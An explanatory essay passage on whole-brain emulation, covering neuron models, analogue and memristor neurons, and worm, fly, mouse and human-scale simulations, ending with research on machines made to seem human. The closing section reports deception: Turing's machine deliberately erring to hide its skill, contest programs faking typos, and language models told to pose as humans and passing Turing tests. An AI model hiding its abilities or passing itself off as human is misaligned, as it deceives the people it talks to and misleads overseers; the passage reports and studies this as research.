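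Beniaguev and colleagues regard the size of their network as an upper bound on the size needed, since a better search might find a smaller one that works as well. But they copied a rat neuron, and human neurons seem harder to copy. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size reproduce models of human cells less accurately. Human cells have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

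The trained network still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it copied. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is a simulation of the neuron, because nothing in its layers corresponds to an ion channel. But a brain model made of such networks might count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons if its synapses could change as real ones do.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its target was itself a model, so the network would reproduce any mistakes in it. Beniaguev and colleagues did not compare the network with a living cell. Abu-Hassan and colleagues did use living cells, but with much simpler input than a neuron receives in a brain.

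### Why silicon neurons have to be slowed down

Analogue circuits are naturally much faster than neurons. A circuit's response time depends on how long a current takes to charge a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. In circuits like Abu-Hassan and colleagues', it is roughly

t = C × U ÷ I

where C is the capacitance, I is the current and U is a voltage of about 0.026 volts that depends on temperature. With a small on-chip capacitor of 1 picofarad and a current of one millionth of an amp, t is 26 billionths of a second. Ion channels take between 0.1 and 100 milliseconds to respond.

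A designer can slow the circuit with a larger capacitor or a smaller current. At a millionth of an amp, a single channel would need a capacitor of about 150 square millimetres, the area of an entire chip, to reach 20 milliseconds, so designers mostly reduce the current. *Neuromorphic silicon neuron circuits* (2011), a survey by Giacomo Indiveri and colleagues, describes many designs that run their transistors below the voltage at which they normally switch on, so very little current flows. Abu-Hassan and colleagues cover the whole biological range with currents of 0.26 to 260 picoamps (trillionths of an amp) and 1-picofarad capacitors.

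The small currents make the circuits less accurate. Below the normal switching voltage, current depends exponentially on voltage, so a difference of 5 millivolts between two supposedly identical transistors changes the current by about 15 percent. Leakage is another problem. Abu-Hassan and colleagues allow for a leak of about 10 picoamps into the circuit that represents the membrane, nearly 40 times the current that sets their slowest response. *An organic artificial cardiomyocyte* notes that slow ionic processes are difficult to reproduce in silicon neurons, and leakage may be part of the reason.

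BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University with 512 analogue neurons, is designed to run about a thousand times faster than biology, so it can reproduce a day of neural activity in about 86 seconds. This speed is useful for experiments on learning, which can take days in an animal. It would be a drawback in an implant, or in a robot whose arm takes half a second to move, because the chip's timing would not match that of the body or the arm.

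Engineers who build a real-time silicon neuron deliberately make it slower than it could be. It must run at this pace to work with living cells, as would chips that replaced a brain's neurons one at a time. The slow pace becomes a limitation the engineers choose only when the silicon no longer has to work with those cells.

That limitation would reduce the power the circuit needs. With the same capacitors and voltages, a circuit that runs a thousand times faster needs about a thousand times the current and power, while the energy per spike stays about the same. A slower circuit takes longer to do the same work, but it needs a much smaller power supply and much less cooling. The slow pace would also be harder to undo than a timer on a digital emulation. An owner could turn up the currents, but would have to raise all of them by the same factor, and at higher currents the transistors no longer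 follow the same equations. The links that carry spikes between neurons would also have to run faster.

### Artificial neurons with biological voltages and chemistry

Some recent artificial neurons use other materials to mimic biological neurons more closely. *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one, built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose spikes match those of living neurons in size, energy and timing. Chemicals in the surrounding fluid change how it fires, much as neuromodulators do in the brain. The team also connected it to a living cell and used it to interpret the cell's state in real time.

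The main part of the artificial neuron is a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The Amherst team made theirs with protein nanowires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*. The memristor switches at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 billionths of an amp, according to the technology news site Refractor. Jun Yao, who led the work, said in UMass Amherst's *Jun Yao and Team Create First Artificial Neurons* that earlier artificial neurons used 10 times the voltage and 100 times the power.

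At the University of Southern California, a team led by Joshua Yang built an artificial neuron in which silver ions move through an oxide to produce a pulse. The university's own account, USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function*, contrasts this physical copy with earlier artificial neurons, which it describes as only mathematical equations. That contrast is overstated, because Abu-Hassan and colleagues' circuits are also physical. Yang's device is more like a neuron in that it uses moving ions, but silver moving through a solid oxide is very different from sodium and potassium passing through proteins in water. *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency* describes controlling ions as finely as ion channels do as "far beyond the capabilities of current artificial systems".

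Mark Hersam's group at Northwestern University makes artificial neurons by partly breaking down a polymer so that current through it rises and then suddenly falls, which produces a spike. The group can adjust the device to fire single spikes, regular series or bursts. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* presents the work as a step towards better brain implants.

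These devices weaken the claim that artificial neurons must use far more power than living ones. They also have less of the speed and precision that the argument from hardware relies on. An artificial neuron that matches a living one in voltage, energy and timing has no obvious advantage over it, and its makers regard that match as an achievement. None of these groups has yet shown that its device reproduces a particular neuron's response to input from thousands of synapses.

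### Adding the noise back

Aldo Faisal, Luc Selen and Daniel Wolpert reviewed the sources of the brain's noise in *Noise in the Nervous System* (2008). Two of the main sources are ion channels and synapses.

An ion channel is a single protein molecule, and heat makes it flicker between open and closed at random. If a patch of membrane has N channels, each open with probability p, the number open at any moment typically differs from its average by a fraction

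√((1 − p) ÷ (N × p))

If each channel independently has a 0.1 probability of being open, the standard deviation of the number of open channels is 30 percent of the mean for 100 channels but only 0.3 percent for a million. Thin fibres, which have few channels, are therefore much noisier than thick ones. In the thinnest axons, a few channels opening by chance can set off a spike without any input.

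Synapses add more noise. They hold their transmitter in small packets, and an arriving spike often fails to release one. If a neuron contacts another through five synapses and each releases a packet half the time, all five fail together on about one spike in 32. London and colleagues found that any difference in the receiving cell's firing then spreads through the cortex.

Random numbers can reproduce both kinds of noise in a digital model. For a synapse, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 whenever a spike arrives and pass the signal on only if the number is below the release probability. For the channels, it can add a random kick to the voltage at every time step. In the integrate-and-fire model, this kick is

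σ × √Δt × z

where σ sets the strength of the noise and z is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root keeps the total noise the same whatever the time step. Halving Δt gives twice as many kicks, but random kicks partly cancel, so each one has to shrink only by a factor of √2.

Leaving out this kind of noise wouldn't necessarily make a better mind, although writing extra code just to make neurons less reliable does seem to fit Harris's word "hobble". Noise can help neurons detect weak signals. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises 10 millivolts above rest, and a weak signal moves it between 6 and 8. The table gives the chance that the voltage crosses the threshold at any one moment.

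| Typical size of the noise | At the signal's peak | At its lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 millivolts | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 millivolts | 16% | 2% |
| 20 millivolts | 46% | 42% |

With very little noise, the neuron never fires and the signal is lost. With a moderate amount, it fires about seven times as often at the peak, so other neurons can follow the signal. With too much, the signal hardly affects the firing. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance. In 1999, David Russell, Lon Wilkens and Frank Moss found it in young paddlefish, which hunt plankton by sensing its faint electric field. The fish detected plankton from farther away when the researchers added a moderate amount of electrical noise to the water. The noise came from outside the fish, so the experiment doesn't prove that a brain's own noise is at the best level.

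Some artificial neurons also use noise to fire. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* compares memristor devices with neurons recorded in the sensory and motor areas of monkeys' brains. One device could imitate several types of cortical neuron by switching between self-sustained spiking and spiking triggered by noise.

Variation may also help animals learn. Young zebra finches babble before they settle on a song. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced a brain region that drives this babbling. The birds' songs immediately became much less varied, which would leave them fewer versions to learn from. But the variety comes from a dedicated circuit and may not depend on noisy channels or synapses.

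Noise also does harm. Some of the scatter in a darts player's throws comes from noise in the nervous system, and an emulated player without it might throw more accurately. But engineers couldn't get this benefit safely by deleting the random numbers everywhere, because the neuron in the example above would stop firing. They would have to find the noise that does only harm, or readjust thresholds and synapses throughout the brain to work with less noise. Either way, they would have to design the improvement, as they would if they gave an emulated person a larger working memory.

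### From one neuron to a brain

Even a very good copy of one neuron might not be good enough for a network, because errors can feed on themselves. Suppose every copied neuron fires 5 percent too often for the input it gets, and 90 percent of each neuron's drive comes from other neurons in the network. The extra spikes cause more extra spikes, and in a simple linear model the final error is

5 percent ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 percent

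Inhibitory neurons and other mechanisms in a real cortex would limit some of this. But testing an isolated cell can't show how much, or whether the copy reproduces those mechanisms correctly.

Modellers also could not fit every cell separately. Abu-Hassan and colleagues recorded each neuron for ten minutes, and at that rate recording 86 billion neurons one after another would take 1.6 million years. Their method also requires slicing up the brain. Without recordings from every cell, modellers would have to infer most of the settings from other evidence.

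Kording and colleagues propose to predict the settings from detailed images of preserved tissue that show its molecules as well as its wiring. They would train a program on samples with both images and recordings of how the cells respond to drugs and other disturbances. They could then apply it to tissue that nobody has recorded. No suitable collection of paired samples exists yet, and the researchers think a useful one would have to cover hundreds of classes of synapse.

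They want separate tests for synapses, whole cells and circuits, since success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The synapse test would include predicting how randomly each synapse releases its transmitter, so a good model would have to match the noise as well as the average. They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the incoming light and record the outgoing spikes. They write that "the program fails" if the method can't produce a working model even there.

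## Simulations of whole nervous systems

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Such a map is probably not enough to copy a nervous system, because nobody has produced a working copy of the worm in the decades since. Researchers have built models that each reproduce a few of its behaviours.

Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published one of the most complete simulations in 2024. They modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, divided each into compartments, and took the connections from the map. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, so they adjusted the strengths until activity rose and fell together in the same combinations of neurons as in recordings from live worms. Then they joined the network to a simulated body. The virtual worm moved towards an attractive substance in zigzags, as real worms do. The model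 leaves out other things real worms do, such as laying eggs and learning to avoid food that has made them ill.

### Predicting what makes a fly feed

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 of them, using a map called FlyWire that researchers traced from electron-microscope images. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. When it fires, the voltage of a neuron downstream changes in proportion to

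W × n × s

where n is the number of synapses between the two, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain, and it was the only number the team left free. Everything else came from the map, from software that predicts which transmitter a neuron releases, and from earlier work on flies.

All the model's neurons are silent until the team activates some of them. When the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, activity spread through the network and, in every run, reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activity reached MN9 in only one of 100 networks, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

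The team then tested the model on living flies. They used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| Prediction | Cell types | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 95 | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That percentage slightly overstates the model's skill, because only 14 types moved the proboscis, and a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is a more informative result and very good for a model with one adjustable number. When the team drove the neurons at 200 spikes a second instead of 50, the model made five more false alarms. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

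Two of the model's failures have likely explanations. Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but it doesn't have this effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second type, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, which drives feeding. In a living fly, Phantom may work by quieting Scapula and so releasing Roundup. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so switching on Phantom can't quiet it further. The other failure involves a cell type called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals. The model doesn't include them. When the team blocked an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides, and did so only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off.

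In a second test, the team used the model to study how flies clean their antennae. When they activated the antennae's touch-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to the small set of neurons that make up the known grooming circuit. The model also correctly reproduced how the circuit responds to different kinds of touch-sensing neurons.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a version of the same fly brain model that runs faster on Intel's neuromorphic chip. *FPGAFly* (October 2026) presented a 166,700-neuron map of the fly on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Faster hardware speeds up experiments on the model but doesn't correct its errors, such as the one about Usnea.

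### The uploaded fly

In 2026, Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Philip Shiu now works, claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The Verge published a rebuttal.

A demonstration of this kind can show that a brain model can steer a virtual body and receive signals back from it. It can't show that the fly's own wiring produces each step of its walk, because the FlyWire map covers only the brain, and the motor neurons for the legs are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The neurons that carry commands from the brain to the cord are also incomplete in the map. That is one reason Shiu and colleagues tested feeding, whose circuit lies entirely inside the map.

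With only that map available, another program has to turn the brain model's output into leg movements. If that program already produces good walking, the virtual fly will look lifelike even when the brain model supplies little more than a direction. One way to test how much the brain model contributes would be to shuffle its connections, as in the feeding experiment, and see whether the fly still behaves normally.

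"Upload" is also a strong word for a model that can't learn and has no neuromodulators. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, described the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, and put full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away.

### A model that outruns biology

The fastest model of cortex runs 22.7 times faster than living cortex. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran it on four AI chips made by the British company Graphcore.

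The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each step takes

0.1 milliseconds ÷ 22.7 = 4.4 microseconds

or about 8,000 ticks of the chips' clock. In that time, the chips do four jobs:

1. They update the voltage of every neuron. There are about 13 neurons for each of the 5,888 cores (the separate processors on a chip).
2. They collect the spikes. At an average of 3.2 spikes per second, about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire in any one step.
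3. They send lists of those 25 neurons between cores.
4. They look up the synapses of each neuron that fired, about 3,880 of them, and add each synapse's strength to the input of the neuron it affects, at the moment when the signal is due to arrive.

The last job is the slowest and the first is the quickest, even though the first contains the equations for the neurons. Delivering 25 spikes to 3,880 synapses each takes about 96,000 additions. The chips can run 35,328 threads at once, so each thread does fewer than three additions on average, and most of the work is finding the right numbers in memory. All the cores also have to wait for the slowest one, and the busiest thread can have five or more times the average load.

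Graphcore's chips suit this work because each core has its own small memory beside it, any part of which it can read in six clock cycles. An ordinary processor often has to wait much longer for data from separate memory chips. Schöfmann and colleagues also arranged the synapses so that each core holds only those running from one group of neurons to another, and therefore needs to check only one group's spikes.

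The same model runs at about 1.9 times real time on conventional processors and 3.7 times on a single graphics card. Using eight Graphcore chips instead of four lowers its top speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time, because the calculations are already so small that the extra communication takes more time than the extra cores save. Neuroscientists want to reach 100 times real time, which would leave one microsecond for each step.

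The chips use about 13 nanojoules to deliver each signal to a synapse, more than 250,000 times the rough figure of 0.05 picojoules for a living brain.

The team checked the model against NEST, a widely used simulation program, and the two agreed on firing rates and other statistics. This confirms that the chips run the model correctly, but not that the model is right about the cortex. The connections are based on data from rats and cats, and the program randomly chooses which individual pairs of neurons to connect. The model uses point neurons, which have no spatial structure, and its synapses don't learn.

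### A model that can't keep up

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform 442 × 10^15 operations a second. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute.

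He called this speed "quite impressive", since models with so much detail, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time. Each neuron is a tree of several hundred compartments, each with its own voltage, which affects the voltages next to it. The program has to solve the equations for the whole tree at every step. The model leaves out some features of real dendrites, though. According to the project page for Neulite, the simulation program the team used, the neurons are "perisomatic", which means that the channels that generate spikes are all close to the cell body.

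Fugaku has 7.6 million cores, so each core simulated about 1.2 neurons. Each Graphcore core simulated 13, yet that model ran more than 700 times faster relative to real time. A large part of the difference must come from the greater detail of the Fugaku model. Its size also slows it down, because spikes have to travel among nearly 159,000 linked computers instead of four chips. A bigger machine would probably not help much unless programmers found a way to split a single neuron between cores.

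Size and irregular wiring can slow a model even when its neurons are simple. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. It has 4.1 million point neurons, fewer than half as many neurons as the mouse model. With one graphics processor for each area, it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

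Arkhipov thinks a detailed model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. It would have more than 600 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the macaque's brain activity would take about six hours.

The detailed mouse model isn't necessarily more accurate than a simpler one. The Allen Institute's own account (Dueweke, 2025) describes a model of 86 connected regions in a resting state, built from the institute's databases of mouse cells and connections. Its synapses don't change with experience, it has no neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov said that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

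### As many neurons as a person

The largest model anyone has run has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues built it at Fudan University in Shanghai and described it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024). It ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

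The model's wiring came from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. The team divided his brain into 23,863 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, about 3.6 million on average. A diffusion scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks. Only 0.72 percent of the possible pairs, about 4 million, had any measured connection. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 12 million for each of those measurements, and the program chose the individual connections at random.

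Rebuilding the model with different random numbers would give every neuron different connections. The man who was scanned presumably remembers his first day at school, and that memory depends on particular synapses. The scan couldn't detect them, so the model can't contain the memory. The model has the right number of neurons in roughly the right places, but none of them corresponds to a particular neuron in his brain.

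The team fitted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, to his brain activity. They had measured this activity with functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood. At rest, the model's signals correlated with his at 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the fitting program kept adjusting the synapses throughout the recording, so the high correlation mostly shows that the model is flexible enough to follow a signal.

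In a second, more informative experiment, the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant he found them. The team fitted the model only in the region where visual signals enter the cortex, and let the rest of the simulated brain respond. The correlation was above 0.98 in the fitted region, but averaged 0.53 over the whole brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem. The team also used the model's activity to predict his ratings. Over 30 pictures, the predictions correlated with his real ratings at 0.575, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

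That result is meaningful because a model with the wrong large-scale wiring would probably have done worse. But functional MRI averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons over a second or more, and very different patterns of spikes can produce the same average. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the journal version, says that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

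Lu and colleagues list many other simplifications. Signals travel between neurons without the delays they have in a brain, and synapses do not change through learning. The model advances in one-millisecond steps, ten times as long as those in the Graphcore model, and has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. A version without these simplifications would run more slowly on the same machine, if it fitted at all. Wang and Aimone think the largest current supercomputers are nearly powerful enough to run a simple model that includes every synapse. They expect computing demands to rise again once modellers add learning and dendrites, and to come mainly from the neurons instead of the synapses.

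### Twenty billion neurons on JUPITER

Futurism reported that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown that the centre's supercomputer, JUPITER, could run a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex. In the paper, Golosio and colleagues projected such a run. The largest network they actually ran had 230 million neurons, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

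The researchers started four processes on a single computer and had each one build its share of a much larger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. They used this test to project how much memory each processor would need and how long construction would take. No neurons fired during the test, so it did not measure how fast the finished network would run.

The network is also wired at random, so any neuron can connect to any other, and each receives 11,250 connections. Engineers use it to test whether their software can handle a network of a given size, and it isn't meant to resemble a real cortex. A successful run on JUPITER would show that the software works at that size, but the network wouldn't see or remember anything.

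The table compares the main models. A speed below 1 means the model runs slower than a living brain. The worm and fly studies were mainly about accuracy, so the table gives no speed for them.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Source of the wiring | Speed relative to real time | Check against a living animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (Zhao and colleagues) | 136 | Thousands | Compartments | Map of the worm's connections | – | Joint activity of neurons, zigzag movement |
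| Fruit fly (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | 50 million | Point neurons | FlyWire map | – | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Patch of cortex (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,169 | 300 million | Point neurons | Statistics from rats and cats | 22.7 | None, only against another program |
| Macaque vision (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons | Studies of monkeys | About 1/15 | None, only against earlier software |
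| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Allen Institute databases | 1/32 | Built from mouse data, overall accuracy not established |
| Human scale (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | MRI of one man | 1/65 to 1/119 | Functional MRI and ratings of the same man |
| Random network (Golosio and colleagues) | 230 million run, 20 billion projected | 2.6 trillion run, 100 trillion projected | Point neurons | Random | No JUPITER run reported | None |

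### How the models fall short

These models bear on the argument from hardware because they are the closest anyone has come to a brain on a chip. Transistors are 10 million times faster than neurons, but the simulated patch of cortex runs 22.7 times faster than real cortex, and the larger models for which the table gives a speed run no faster than real brain tissue. The builders worked hard to make the models faster because they want to study diseases that develop over months.

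The patch of cortex is the only model that clearly runs faster than biology, but it isn't a mind. It has no eyes or muscles and performs no task, so it does nothing sooner than a person could. Somebody might one day run a whole brain of such simple neurons faster than real time, but its speed wouldn't show whether neurons that simple are enough for it to think at all.

The errors in these models also count against the argument. The fly model contains no more information about food than a fly does, and it misses the effects of Phantom and Usnea because its builders had to leave out resting activity and neuropeptides. It keeps responding to sugar however often sugar is offered, whereas a real fly stops when it is full. This stamina comes from an omission, as it would in an emulated person without adenosine.

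### Why data is the main barrier

Shiu and colleagues did not know how strong each synapse is, and a faster computer would not have supplied that data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that the main barrier to better models is "more and higher quality experimental data", ahead of hardware and algorithms. Hardware still limits models of mammal brains. Researchers can already run a model of a whole fly brain on a single device, but they still don't have an emulation of a fly.

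Nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would accept a recording of more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and even the worm doesn't have one. The best current methods each lack something:

- Calcium imaging uses dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. It covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but the glow fades slowly and blurs spikes that come close together.
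- Voltage imaging can pick out single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons.
- Electrodes also detect single spikes, in several thousand neurons at a time.

The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, getting from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 70 years. In humans, no current method could record anywhere near that many neurons without opening the skull and filling the brain with instruments. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* predicts that, because of physical limits, researchers will have to infer most of a large brain's activity from a sample.

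Maps of wiring have improved much faster. Tracing the connections of one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and costs about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1, which the summary gives as a possible price by 2030, it would cost $86 billion. Human neurons are much larger than those of larval zebrafish, so tracing each one takes more work.

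Even a perfect map would not show how strong the synapses are. According to Kording and colleagues, an electron-microscope image shows a synapse's size and shape, but a synapse that looks normal may be strong, weak or silent. Its effect depends on which receptor molecules it contains, how they are arranged, and the channels in the branch where it sits. The FlyWire map doesn't show these molecules, so the fly model had to treat every synapse as equally strong.

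Recordings of activity alone don't solve the problem. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together, and each time they do, C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts. A might contribute 9 millivolts and B only 1, or each might contribute 5. A longer recording won't help, because every joint spike gives the same total. But if a drug later silences A, C's response falls to 1 millivolt in the first case and 5 in the second. To find out which case is right, a researcher has to silence or stimulate A or B separately and measure C's response. In a real brain, C may have thousands of inputs, many of which tend to fire together.

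Kording and colleagues therefore want to pair their molecular images with recordings of responses to disturbances. Researchers would have to record the responses first, because mapping a brain destroys it. Scientists have matched structure with activity in some pieces of brain, including part of a mouse's visual cortex, but these datasets generally lack the molecular data, the responses to disturbances or the measurements of current that the method would need.

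Janne Lappalainen and colleagues avoided some of these measurements in a 2024 model of the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed, assumed that the system's job is to detect motion, and had a program adjust the unknown settings until the model did this well. Kording and colleagues regard this as a useful workaround, but point out that the settings depend on the assumed task. If the real circuit also does something else, researchers may have to fit the model again. The method would be especially awkward for copying a particular person. The program would fit the model to a task instead of to her, so the model might be better or worse at the task than she is. An exact match would need data on how well she does it.

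Even with all this data, researchers couldn't check a copy by comparing it spike for spike with the original. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and more than 42 billion synapses. Adding a single spike to the model affected the whole network almost as soon as the delays between neurons allowed. London and colleagues found the same sensitivity in rats. Researchers have not yet agreed on standards for checking a copy by its statistics, behaviour or responses to disturbances.

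Researchers are more hopeful about emulating small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade, and puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to take a few decades. Emulating a fly would be a much cheaper way to find out which details matter. If researchers had data on the molecules, wiring and activity of the same fly, they could remove one kind of detail from the model at a time and see when it stopped behaving like that fly.

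## Machines limited on purpose to match people

Brain models perform worse than people even when nobody limits them on purpose. Machines that engineers build to do human tasks in some other way often have the opposite problem of outperforming people, which the mathematician Alan Turing described before any such machine existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

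Turing didn't comment on the error there. Later in the paper, he considered the objection that a machine would give itself away by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately. The pause hides its speed in the same way. He also noted that a man pretending to be a computer would be too slow and inaccurate to fool anyone.

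Turing's machine can still do accurate arithmetic even though it is programmed to make mistakes, and its owner could make it answer correctly by changing one instruction. An emulated person who forgets to carry the one has no such concealed ability. An interrogator who saw only the wrong answer couldn't tell the two apart.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, began in Boston in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, describes how ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, conversed with six programs and four people. The winner was a program by Joseph Weintraub, and one of its tricks was to imitate human typing errors, according to The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992). Some judges mistook a woman for a computer because they didn't think a person could know so much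 about Shakespeare.

Those typing errors served to excuse the contest programs' poor conversation, whereas Turing's wrong sum hid his machine's skill at arithmetic. Eugene Goostman, a program that convinced 33 percent of the judges in a 2014 test that it was human, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) note in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that this persona made interrogators more forgiving of its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge.

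### Language models in the Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests on language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games with the best instructions they tried. Real people passed in 66 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22 percent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with similar results: 54 percent for GPT-4, 67 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA.

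In both tests, the interrogator talked to one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's own format, in which the interrogator chats with a person and an AI system side by side. This format is probably harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. In each round, the interrogator chatted with both witnesses for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human.

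The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and instructed it to seem human. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine, rather than the person, to be the human in 1,023 games. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
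|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's result. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts on seven models, so these results are for a persona carefully selected to pass as human. The programs also sent each message after a delay that depended on its length, much like the pause in Turing's example.

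Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes, so a machine had to fool people at least 30 percent of the time. Even without the persona, both newer models did this, but they failed Jones and Bergen's stricter standard, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance.

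Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, when an exact match would have been 50 percent. The model had been told to act like an ordinary person, and it was superhuman in the narrow sense that it seemed human more often than the real people did. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and the model fitted that idea better than many real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

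Very few interrogators tried to expose the machine by testing its strengths. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they judged a witness to be human because the witness lacked some piece of knowledge, they were usually right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won because they made mistakes as a person would. He also thought the models were better at appearing human than at working out how to do it.

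The persona is therefore only partly a deliberate limitation. It makes the model show less of its knowledge and polish, but it also gives it a way of speaking that it didn't adopt on its own.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, it won 59 percent of its games, while LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could last for hours, use expert interrogators and reward correct answers.

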